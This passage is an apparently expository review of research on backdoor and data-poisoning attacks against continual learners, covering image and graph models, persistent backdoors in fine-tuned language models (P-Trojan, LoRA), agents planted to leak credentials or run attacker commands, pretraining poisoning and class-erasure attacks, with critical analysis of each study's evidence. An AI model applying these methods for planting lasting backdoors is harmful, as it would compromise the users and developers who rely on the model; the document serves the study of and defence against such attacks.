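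These figures are a rough guide because the formula adds up the changes of all the neurons in a layer before taking the size of the total, so changes in opposite directions cancel. The comparison also lacks an unprotected network, so it doesn't show how much any method reduced the changes. No layer was the most stable under every method. EWC changed the third hidden layer most, Learning without Forgetting the first, and A-GEM the second.

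A second measurement looked at single neurons, in a ResNet18 that learned split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM. After Task 1, Guo and colleagues picked the 200 neurons with the highest Fisher information and 200 others at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36. (An appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the sizes are uncertain, but the gap runs the same way.)

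A-GEM doesn't penalize weight changes, so an EWC-style penalty can't explain why the important neurons stayed the same. Guo and colleagues suggest that different tasks rely on different neurons, since the largest overlap they found between two tasks was 6.4%. In the one-weight example, this would mean that later tasks never use the weight. But if that were the whole explanation, an unprotected network would hardly forget anything, because later tasks wouldn't overwrite the neurons an old task needs. A-GEM may itself have produced the separation by blocking the steps that would have damaged old knowledge. Repeating the measurement without A-GEM would help distinguish the two explanations.

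### Two attacks built to last

Guo and colleagues used these measurements to design two attacks. In the latent task backdoor, the attacker controls the whole training process for one task and has no part in any other. The attacker ranks neurons by Fisher information on that task's clean data, chooses most of the top 2%, and changes their weights so that the trigger acts through them. The training loss is

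$$L = L_{\text{trigger}} + \max(0,\; L_{\text{clean}} - \varepsilon)$$

where $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. The clean images count only when their loss rises above the small threshold $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can concentrate on the trigger while keeping ordinary accuracy acceptable.

The ranking uses the same quantity that EWC uses to decide which weights to protect. In the one-weight example, this amounts to moving the trigger from a weight with $F = 0.0001$ to one with $F = 0.01$.

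Guo and colleagues planted the trigger in either important or random neurons in networks trained with A-GEM, in 20 runs with different random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the trigger was in important neurons, but rose sharply from Task 2 when it was in random ones. Because the protection was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that a backdoor's survival depends on which neurons hold it.

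In the blind task backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss and never sees the data. The altered code adds the trigger to some training examples and minimises

$$L_{\text{blind}} = L_{\text{clean}} + c\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

with $c$ setting the weight of the triggered examples. During later tasks, the code also tries to stop the value of $L_{\text{blind}}$ on each earlier task from rising by more than about 5%. That value includes the loss on triggered images, so the code goes on maintaining the backdoor throughout training. The blind attack is therefore no test of whether a false association survives clean training. Checking the limit also seems to require examples from the earlier tasks, which many continual learners don't keep.

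The table shows results for ResNet18 on split CIFAR-10, with the backdoor planted in Task 1 (all figures in %). Context-dependent gating switches on a different subset of units for each task.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, latent attack | Success, latent attack | Success, blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 81 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| EWC | 86 | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| Context-dependent gating | 86 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
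| Learning without Forgetting | 88 | 83 | 90 | 95 |
| Generative replay | 64 | 63 | 89 | 94 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 88 | 93 | 92 |

Across two networks and three benchmarks, the latent attack succeeded 82% to 95% of the time and the blind attack 85% to 99%. When the trigger was an orange ball in front of the camera, the latent attack succeeded 86% of the time with Learning without Forgetting and 82% with generative replay. On a text classifier that learned ten tasks, the latent attack's success rate averaged 93% and fell to 85% by the last task.

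The table doesn't show which methods retain a backdoor best, because it gives no success rates from just after Task 1. A separate test tracked the latent attack over time. With EWC, its success rate fell by less than 2 points per task on split MNIST and less than 1.4 on permuted MNIST. With A-GEM, it fell by about 0.8 points per task on both. Even a backdoor designed to last fades a little, and a loss of 1.4 points per task would add up to about 13 points over nine more tasks.

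One result suggests that a backdoor can survive even when the training method fails to prevent forgetting. On permuted MNIST, generative replay largely failed even without an attack, averaging 22% accuracy with a small network and 37% with ResNet18, yet the latent attack succeeded 91% of the time on both. However, a badly trained network might give the attacker's label to many images anyway. Ruling this out would require the rate for an unpoisoned model, which the tables don't include.

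The MNIST results are also open to doubt, because the trigger may have barely changed the images. Guo and colleagues describe it as a 4 × 4 square of pixels with value 0 in the bottom right corner. In the usual encoding 0 means black, and that corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black already. They may have rescaled the images so that 0 was a shade of grey, but they don't say so. The CIFAR-10 photographs don't have this problem.

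Both attackers do far more than poison data, and with that much access they could compromise any model. The latent attack is more plausible when the attacker trains a model and publishes its weights, and other people then train it further on their own clean data. Even then, the attack doesn't show that someone who only supplies images could plant a lasting backdoor.

### A backdoor from 25 poisoned images

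In *Attack On Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024) gave the attacker much less access. The attacker supplies the images for one class, knows nothing about other suppliers' data, and can't see the model or change any labels. The attacker alters at most 25 images, which is 0.1% of the data in their main benchmark, ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of 200 kinds of object.

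The attack targets prompt-based learners in the class-incremental setting. The attacker has no access to the model, so they train a stand-in on public images and tune the trigger against it. Between rounds of tuning, they train the stand-in further on new data, so the trigger has to work on a model that keeps changing, as the real one will.

The table gives the success rate (in %) after the last task, averaged over images from all tasks, when the attacker's class belonged to Task 1. The columns divide the same 200 classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Prompt gradient projection (PGP) is an extra safeguard against forgetting.

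| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| L2P with PGP | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DualPrompt with PGP | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Someone who only supplies data can plant a backdoor that outlasts 19 clean tasks, at least in this kind of learner. Nguyen and colleagues also showed the triggered images to models they had not poisoned, a check that many backdoor studies omit. Those models never gave the attacker's label. Triggers tuned with a more common loss function fooled unpoisoned models 34% to 97% of the time, so a success rate near 100% with those triggers would have been little evidence of a backdoor.

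Nguyen and colleagues also tested an ordinary attack, Narcissus, on five tasks of bird photographs. Its success rate dropped steeply as the model learned more tasks, ending between 10% and 58% depending on the learner and the attacker's public images, while their own attack stayed above 99.9%. The two attacks differed in both the changing stand-in and the loss function, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

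Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of the prompts suggests why the trigger lasts. In one learner, triggered images consistently matched a prompt that clean images matched least. Later clean tasks would rarely select that prompt and so would rarely change it, which may be why the backdoor survives, as with the unused weight in the example. CODA-Prompt fits this account, because it blends all its prompts for every image instead of picking a few. Nguyen and colleagues think the clean prompts dilute the trigger's effect, but dilution alone doesn't explain why the attack held up so well over ten tasks and then fell to 71% over twenty.

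Nguyen and colleagues argue that these learners' ability to remember becomes a weakness under attack, but they also report that the backdoor is subject to catastrophic forgetting in long task sequences. On L2P, the attack succeeded slightly more often when the attacker's class arrived in the last of ten tasks (99.9%) than in the first (99.6%).

Their main experiments include no learner without protection, so the closest comparison is between learners with and without PGP. Over 20 tasks, PGP raised the attack's success rate by 0.6 points on L2P and 0.8 on DualPrompt. But it raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, so it hardly reduced forgetting. Success rates were also already close to 100%, so the comparison could not have revealed much of an effect.

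### Contrastive learning: an argument without measurements

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar examples similar internal representations and to push different examples apart. Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, argue that this makes backdoors unusually durable. (IoT, the internet of things, refers to networked devices such as sensors and smart meters.) The learner they have in mind minimises

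$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}}(D_t \cup M) + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

where $D_t$ is the new data, $M$ is a store of old examples, and the second term preserves the relations between representations that the network learned before.

Suppose an attacker inserts examples containing the trigger among those of the target class. Every time the learner replays a stored poisoned example, the first term pulls it towards that class again, and the second term makes later training less likely to undo this. The damage would be in the representations rather than the final classifier, so replacing the classifier might not remove it. Alfous and Kuniyilh consider attackers with several kinds of access, including control of a sensor, the stored examples, or one of many devices that jointly train a model.

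Alfous and Kuniyilh rate persistence in the representations as "moderate" for a model trained once, "moderate" for ordinary continual learning and "high" for contrastive continual learning. They base these ratings on analysis alone and give no success rates to support them. A model trained once is also a poor baseline, because it is never updated and so keeps its backdoor entirely. The right baseline would be sequential training without replay or distillation, the two mechanisms they claim preserve the backdoor.

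The argument also depends on the store containing poisoned examples. If the store contains only clean examples, replay reinforces the true classes and does not rehearse the trigger.

### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation database, using information passed along the links between them. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attacks continual learners that use these networks. The trigger is a small cluster of extra nodes attached to the node the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker sees the whole model and can change anything about the training for Task 1, including the loss and the weights, but has no access afterwards. The latent task backdoor requires about as much power.

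The attack rests on a simple relation. Let $\Phi$ be the gap between the loss on triggered inputs and the loss on the clean data of Task 1:

$$\Phi(\theta) = L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

Forgetting-prevention keeps $L_{\text{clean}}$ low. If the gap is small and stays small, $L_{\text{trigger}}$ must stay low as well, and the backdoor survives. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ alters the gap by roughly

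$$\Delta\Phi \approx (g_{\text{trigger}} - g_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

where the two $g$ terms are the gradients of the two losses. The attacker therefore designs a trigger whose gradient resembles that of the clean data. Any later update that spares the clean knowledge then tends to spare the backdoor too.

Li and colleagues use this to prove that the trigger loss stays below a bound that grows with the total size of the later weight changes. They assume that methods that prevent forgetting keep those changes small. This is doubtful for replay, because Guo and colleagues found that the weights moved a good deal under it. The proof also requires the clean gradient to have a direction, but the attacker computes that gradient after training on the clean data, when it should be close to zero.

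The proof gives a reason to expect what Li and colleagues call the "persistence paradox", that mechanisms against forgetting can stabilise a backdoor. But the same reasoning applies to any later training that leaves Task 1 intact, whether or not a protection method is the cause.

The table shows final results, in percent, for a replay-based learner on CoraFull, a citation network that Li and colleagues divided into 35 two-class tasks. They adapted the latent task backdoor and P-Trojan to graphs. P-Trojan is an attack on language models from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025).

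| Attack on Task 1 | Success, task-incremental | Accuracy, task-incremental | Success, class-incremental | Accuracy, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93 | – | 78 |
| Eight earlier graph attacks | 50–55 | 72–86 | 3 | 14–19 |
| Latent task backdoor | 83 | 82 | 3 | 39 |
| P-Trojan | 89 | 85 | 68 | 59 |
| BadGCL | 99 | 93 | 99 | 78 |

In the task-incremental setting the model chooses between two classes, so success rates of 50% to 55% are no better than guessing. The eight earlier attacks had effectively stopped working in both settings. The latent task backdoor's success rate also fell to between 3% and 7% in every class-incremental test, a setting in which Guo and colleagues had not tried it.

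The accuracy results weaken this comparison. The attackers poisoned only a small part of one task out of 35, yet average accuracy over all the tasks fell from 78% to below 20% under the earlier attacks. So little poisoned data shouldn't cause such a large drop, so something else probably went wrong in those runs, perhaps in how Li and colleagues adapted the attacks. The earlier attacks' backdoors vanished from models that had also forgotten most of what they had correctly learned, so it remains unclear whether the backdoors would vanish from a model that remembered its tasks.

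Li and colleagues' tests of BadGCL's components are more informative. Without gradient matching, the backdoor no longer persisted well. Removing a term that keeps the trigger's effect steady across layers lowered the final success rate in the class-incremental setting from 99% to 92%. The full attack also reached 98% success on CoraFull against a learner that constrains its weights instead of replaying data, and changing the order of the clean tasks hardly affected its success rates.

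In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the 5th, 10th or 15th of 20 tasks with a repeat of the first task, and the attack's success rate rose each time. They take this as a sign that harmlessly revisiting an old task strengthens the backdoor. However, they describe the repeated task both as a benign revisit and as "the poisoned first task". If it still contained the poisoned nodes, the model was trained on them a second time, which could explain the rise.

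All of BadGCL's main experiments use forgetting-prevention, so they don't test the persistence paradox directly. The P-Trojan experiments compare training a language model with and without forgetting-prevention. The backdoor's success rate was 67% after plain training on other tasks, and 100% when the trainers replayed data from the original task or froze part of the model.

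## Planted behaviour in language models that are fine-tuned again and again

Most people who adapt a language model download weights that someone else has published and fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they want done. Later they may fine-tune it again for another task, so the model learns tasks in sequence like any continual learner. Whoever published the weights may have planted a backdoor in them before any of this fine-tuning.

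Cui, Han and colleagues introduced the P-Trojan attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The attacker controls all training before the model's release but none afterwards, and doesn't know which tasks users will fine-tune it on. The users have clean data and don't suspect anything. Planting a backdoor is easy with that much access, so the open question is how long it lasts.

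### Ordinary triggers fade

The attacker targeted the task of judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, and trained the model to refuse prompts that ended with a trigger of a few tokens (words or pieces of words). The poison made up 40% of the training data, far more than the 1% in the image experiments, but an attacker who runs the training does not need to hide it.

The users then fine-tuned the model in two rounds: a clean-up round on clean examples of the same sentiment task, and a cross-task round on maths word problems and short programming exercises. The table shows the success rates (in %) of four attacks. BadNet uses fixed rare tokens, BadNet-CE tunes the tokens to make the attacker's answer as likely as possible, and BadEdit changes the weights directly.

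| Model | Attack | At release | After clean-up | After cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | BadNet | 100 | 70 | under 30 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| | BadEdit | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
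| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Tuning a trigger for immediate success did little to help it survive. On the largest model, BadNet-CE's success rate fell from 100% to 4% in the clean-up round.

BadEdit seems to be an exception on the two larger models, where its success rate hardly changed. On the smallest model, it fell from 69% to 48% in the clean-up round. However, Cui and colleagues kept BadEdit's original settings and don't say which answer it targeted. If the target was one of the two sentiment labels, a model that ignored the trigger would still give that answer about half the time, and all of BadEdit's success rates after fine-tuning are close to that.

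### Gradient alignment

Like BadGCL, P-Trojan uses a trigger whose gradient resembles that of the clean task, so that clean training helps the backdoor survive. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean task and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered prompts with the attacker's answer. A small clean training step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss to roughly

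$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the last term is positive and the clean step lowers the backdoor loss too. The usual measure of how far two directions agree is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_b, g_c) = \frac{g_b \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the model has only two weights, with $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine is then 0.6, and a clean step of size 0.1 lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.06. If $g_b$ were $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the same step would raise the backdoor loss by about 0.06.

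P-Trojan searches for a trigger with a high cosine, then trains the model on it. To keep the calculation manageable, it computes gradients with respect to the model's last-layer representations rather than all its weights. In one comparison, the success rate of a BadNet trigger with a cosine of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70% after clean training, while that of a P-Trojan trigger with a cosine of 0.60 stayed at 100%.

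The cosine of 0.20 is positive, so by the formula clean training should have helped the BadNet trigger slightly, although Cui and colleagues describe it as a conflict between the two tasks. The approximation holds only for a small step, and gradients change over a long training run. Agreement in the last layer also doesn't guarantee agreement across all the weights. The cosine may therefore predict survival less reliably than the comparison suggests.

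They also derive a limit on how far fine-tuning can raise the backdoor loss:

$$L_b(\theta+\delta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G \cos(g_b, g_c)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the weights, $\Delta$ is its maximum size, $G$ is a cap on the size of the gradients, $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss can curve, and $\upsilon$ is a constant that links last-layer gradients to weight gradients. A higher cosine lowers the limit on how much the backdoor loss can rise. Even with a cosine of 1, the formula rules out a rise only if $\Delta$ is at most $2\upsilon G/\beta$, so a large enough update could still remove the backdoor.

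The derivation rests on strong assumptions. The loss on the attacked task must not rise during fine-tuning, meaning the model must not forget that task. The model's activation functions must be linear or softmax, although real language models also use others. The user's update must follow the gradient of the attacked task. This is true of the clean-up round, but in the cross-task round the gradients come from maths and programming, unless the user mixes in old sentiment data. The last step also wrongly puts the largest possible gradient sizes into the term being subtracted, which makes the limit lower than the argument justifies. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect the planted behaviour to persist, but does not guarantee it.

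### The same attack with protection on and off

Cui and colleagues ran the cross-task round on the 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways. The first simply trained all the weights. The second used a form of replay, adding 2,000 clean sentiment examples to the roughly 5,500 new ones. The third froze part of the model.

| Cross-task training | Attack success | Accuracy, sentiment (old task) | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, programming |
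|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 67 | 81 | 46 | 46 |
| With clean replay | 100 | 88 | 41 | 46 |
| With freezing | 100 | 95 | 58 | 10 |

This comparison is close to a direct test of the claim that preventing forgetting makes an attack worse, because every run used the same attack and the same new tasks, and one run had no protection against forgetting. The replayed examples were clean, so replay could not have retrained the model on the trigger.

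Replay provides better evidence than freezing that a backdoor can survive further training. The model trained with replay learned programming as well as the unprotected model and did only slightly worse at maths, so it kept its backdoor while learning new skills. The model trained with freezing scored only 10% on programming, and a model that learns so little may keep its backdoor simply because its weights have hardly changed.

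The gap between 67% and 100% is probably too large to come from the choice of test prompts. All the success rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 triggered prompts per test and a margin of error of about nine points around 67%. Differences between training runs could still explain the gap, because the table gives one result per method with no spread over repeated runs.

The attack already succeeded 100% of the time before the cross-task round, so replay preserved the backdoor rather than strengthening it. Plain training would have weakened it. Replay still harms the user, because the trigger works every time on the model trained with it, compared with two times in three on the model trained without it.

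The attacker had also optimised the trigger for replay, which adds the gradient of the old sentiment task to every stage of later training. P-Trojan aligns the backdoor with that gradient, an advantage that ordinary triggers lack. In the clean-up round, clean sentiment examples alone removed BadNet from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The main experiments used replay for the two larger models, and BadNet-CE on Llama still fell from 77% to 29% in the cross-task round. Nobody ran that attack without replay, so it is unknown whether replay slowed or sped up its decline.

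According to the appendix, the smallest model's cross-task round had no replay, although the caption of the main results suggests otherwise. P-Trojan still kept a 99% success rate on that model. The model also forgot little of the sentiment task, with accuracy falling only from 93% to 91%. Protection against forgetting can preserve a backdoor only if training without that protection would have damaged the backdoor.

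Other checks with P-Trojan show that the backdoor persists in more settings, but they don't vary the protection against forgetting. The backdoor still had a 98% success rate when the cross-task round came before the clean-up round, and a 100% success rate when it was planted in the maths task instead of the sentiment task. The comparison of training methods still comes from one small model, one attack and one amount of replay. Repeating it with BadNet-CE and with several amounts of replay would show whether preventing forgetting helps backdoors in general to persist, or mainly those designed to resemble the old task.

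### A second test of replay

In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) report that replay amplified a backdoor in larger models, which take both images and text. The backdoor makes the model discriminate. When the model diagnoses skin lesions from photographs, the trigger causes errors mainly for women. The attacker tunes the trigger against simulated rounds of later fine-tuning, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with their stand-in model.

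The measure is the gap in accuracy between men and women when the trigger is present. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the gap was 49 points at release and 31 after two more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. Two earlier attacks that were not designed to last started with larger gaps, of 64 and 56 points, but ended between 6 and 10. As in P-Trojan's results, the planted behaviour lasted better when the attack was designed to survive further fine-tuning.

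The replay result is much less certain. Luo and Shu report a final gap of 71 points with replay and 58 to 69 points with three other training methods. But in their main results, for what appears to be the same model and data, the gap for those three methods is 28 to 33 points. They also don't say whether the replay store included any of the attacker's poisoned examples from the first stage of training. If it did, the model trained on them again in later rounds.

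Their main results include a cleaner comparison of the three methods. Two have safeguards against forgetting, and the third is plain LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small trainable update to its frozen weights. The final gap was 31 points with plain LoRA and 28 and 33 points with the two safeguards. Accuracy without the trigger was about 95% to 96% for all three, so they differed little in any forgetting that could have affected the backdoor.

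### When fine-tuning changes less of the model

LoRA resembles the freezing method in Cui and colleagues' experiment. In place of the original weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + sBA$$

where $W$ stays fixed, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that the user trains, and $s$ scales their product. Its main purpose is to save memory and computing, but it may also leave a backdoor in place.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on clean data. They planted ordinary backdoors in three language models using one dataset, then fine-tuned the models on another. The table shows attack success (in %) for a rare-word trigger, with full fine-tuning first and LoRA second.

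| Model | Film reviews | Product reviews | Grammar judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78 / 100 | 43 / 93 | 100 / 100 |
| RoBERTa | 14 / 100 | 46 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LLaMA | 34 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Results were similar when the trigger was a whole sentence. The backdoor's success rate was never lower after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Keeping the original weights can therefore preserve both ordinary backdoors and those optimised to survive fine-tuning.

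The LLaMA results on film reviews also count against part of the objection to the freezing experiment. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned model scored 51% on this task, no better than guessing. LoRA fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 96% and left the backdoor's success rate at 100%, so a model can learn a new task well and still keep its backdoor.

Luong and Chen think backdoors survive LoRA fine-tuning mainly because of the size and direction of LoRA's update. The update's largest effect on any input was far smaller than that of the original weights. When they multiplied the finished update by increasing values of $s$, the attack's success rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. At $s = 128$, ordinary accuracy also fell. Full fine-tuning often changes the weights enough to remove a backdoor, but when the new task was judging grammar, every backdoor still succeeded at least 98%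 of the time.

### Larger models and agents

Most 2026 studies of larger models measure how well planted behaviour survives further fine-tuning, but they don't compare training with and without forgetting-prevention methods. Several use agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as by editing files or running commands. The output an attacker plants in an agent can therefore be a harmful action.

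In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in a supplied model survives the steps that turn it into a software agent. The backdoor makes the agent leak credentials when it reads code that contains the trigger, and it worked on all 100 test cases when the model was released. The developer then fine-tunes the model on clean records of solved programming tasks, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks it attempts. The table gives success rates (in %) after this training for that ordinary backdoor and for one refined to persist.

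| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Refined, after fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor at every model size, and the reinforcement learning that followed had almost no effect on the rest. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate a hundred times smaller than fine-tuning and far fewer steps, so it may not have changed the weights enough to matter.

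Zhan and colleagues also adapted P-Trojan to the 7-billion-parameter agent, using an earlier split of the data. After fine-tuning, P-Trojan succeeded 52% of the time, against 40% for the ordinary backdoor in the same test. Gradient alignment still helped, but it did not produce the near-perfect persistence that Cui and colleagues found in small models. The agents were fine-tuned for 3,000 updates on long task records, a harder test than two short rounds of fine-tuning.

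Two other experiments on ordinary backdoors found results between survival and complete loss. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger based on input length that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters. They planted one backdoor and then fine-tuned the agent to learn a second, unrelated one. This erased the first backdoor in about 56% of cases. In others, it survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. The later training didn't use ordinary clean data, so the 56% isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

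Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how similar the new task is to the old one, but the results conflict. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) reports that conditional behaviours planted for useful purposes, such as safety controls, often survived fine-tuning on similar instructions, while training on code could weaken them. In Luong and Chen's experiments, full fine-tuning damaged backdoors most when the new task was similar and least when it was grammar. Similar data may preserve the features that a backdoor relies on, but they may also contain examples that correct it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the trigger and on how the attacker planted it.

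A backdoor can also enter much earlier, through the web text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the text. Their attacker, unlike those above, could only add documents. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean data, trained it on people's preferences between answers, and finally used reinforcement learning.

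The most successful attack used a trigger that occurs naturally in the target's own files. On the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, it succeeded on 92% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91% after preference training and 93% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. A rate of 93% could therefore come from a success rate as low as 8% per attempt, so these results aren't comparable with the single-attempt figures in the other studies. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

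Just after pretraining the success rate was low, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format and so made the backdoor usable. The form of the poison mattered even more. Documents that stated the planted rule as a fact led to the 93% success rate, while sample conversations that showed the behaviour led to only 3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned response pattern more easily than a belief.

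The final success rate also rose with model size, from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend in their agents, where the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of the backdoor than the 30-billion-parameter one. Their attacker planted the backdoor after pretraining, which cut the share of software problems the largest model could solve from 34% to 7%. Neither study therefore shows how well a planted behaviour would last in the much larger models that companies deploy.

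## Erasing learned classes by poisoning a later task

An erasure attack poisons a later task so that the model fails on ordinary images of an earlier one. The attacker only has to deliver the poisoned data, whereas someone who plants a backdoor must also tamper with the model's inputs afterwards. Any test on the earlier task will show the damage, but the owner may no longer have the old data needed to test the model.

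### Flipped labels

In the simplest erasure attack, the attacker takes images from an earlier task, gives them wrong labels and adds them to the training data for a later task. If Task 1 was to tell 0s from 1s, the attacker adds 0s labelled 1 and 1s labelled 0 to a batch of 8s and 9s. Training then lowers the error on the false labels and raises it on the true ones.

Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, tested this attack on a sequence of three tasks with ten classes each: handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. They added mislabelled digits to the second and third tasks, making up 10% of the data. With EWC, accuracy on the digits fell from 67% to 5%.

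The model's 5% accuracy was below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned to avoid the correct answer rather than simply forgotten the digits. The effect is clearer with two classes. A follow-up paper, *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), attacked generative replay on split MNIST with 5% of mislabelled images. Accuracy on the first pair of digits fell from 87% to 4%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Flipped labels therefore replace the old knowledge with a false association that shows on every ordinary image, rather than just erasing it.

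Like some of the backdoors described earlier, this attack requires images from the old task, which stand out in the new batch.

### Noise in place of false labels

Li and Ditzler therefore looked for a clean-label attack that uses only images from the new task. It relies on the fact that training data affect the weights only through the gradient. If a slightly altered picture of a shirt, correctly labelled "shirt", produces the same gradient as a 3 labelled "7", then training on the shirt does the same damage as training on the mislabelled 3. The attacker looks for altered images $X'_{\text{new}}$ that satisfy

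$$\nabla_\theta L(X'_{\text{new}},\, Y_{\text{new}}) \approx \nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{old}},\, Y_{\text{flipped}})$$

and measures the match by the cosine between the two gradients. Each pixel may change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This version still requires data from the old task to compute the right-hand side, and the attacker must be able to read the model's weights.

The table shows Task 1 accuracy (in %) after the last task. "Noisy" images are the clean-label poison, and the percentages are their share of each later task.

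| Benchmark | Method | No attack | 5% noisy | 20% noisy | 10% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing, characters | EWC | 67 | 61 | 51 | 5 |
| | Online EWC | 69 | 63 | 51 | 3 |
| | Synaptic intelligence | 66 | 63 | 54 | 4 |
| Rotated MNIST | EWC | 73 | 69 | 67 | 34 |
| | Online EWC | 68 | 62 | 57 | 25 |
| | Synaptic intelligence | 59 | 56 | 45 | 27 |

The noise does far less damage than flipped labels. On the first benchmark, it lowered EWC's accuracy by 16 points with 20% of the data poisoned, while flipping labels lowered it by 62 points with only 10% poisoned. The match between gradients is only approximate, and it holds for one setting of the weights, which soon change during training. The attack was still selective, since accuracy on clothing and characters hardly changed.

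One entry in the table is probably wrong, because the published results for EWC and online EWC with 20% noisy images are identical to two decimal places on all three tasks, including the margins of error. One set looks like a copy of the other. The first benchmark is harder than its description as task-incremental suggests, because all three tasks share the same ten output units, so one unit has to represent the digit 3, a dress and a Japanese character. Even without an attack, EWC classified only 41% of the clothing images correctly.

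A second team soon reported a similar attack on EWC and synaptic intelligence, also using variants of MNIST. *PACOL* then made the noise more durable by matching gradients at a series of weight settings along a simulated training run. It also introduced "grey-box" and "black-box" versions, in which the attacker can't see the model and instead trains a stand-in on similar data from the old task. The black-box attacker doesn't know the network's design either.

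The table shows accuracy on Task 1 (in %) for generative replay when the last two of five tasks are poisoned. The noisy images come from the attacker who can see the model.

| Benchmark | No attack | 1% noisy | 5% noisy | 1% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93 | 87 | 83 | 50 |
| Split MNIST | 87 | 72 | 66 | 23 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 71 | 69 | 60 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 77 | 76 | 77 |

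Access to the model gave the attacker little advantage. With 5% noisy images on split MNIST, accuracy fell to 66% with access and to 64% without it. On CIFAR-10, neither kind of poison lowered accuracy much at these rates.

Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than weight penalties, but their results support this only for flipped labels. On rotated MNIST with 1% flipped labels, generative replay lost 44 points and the three weight-penalty methods lost between 2 and 11, probably because a model poisoned in Task 4 mislabels the replayed images for Task 5. With 5% noisy images, replay lost 10 points and the weight penalties lost between 7 and 12, although the replay experiments limited the attacker to smaller changes per pixel.

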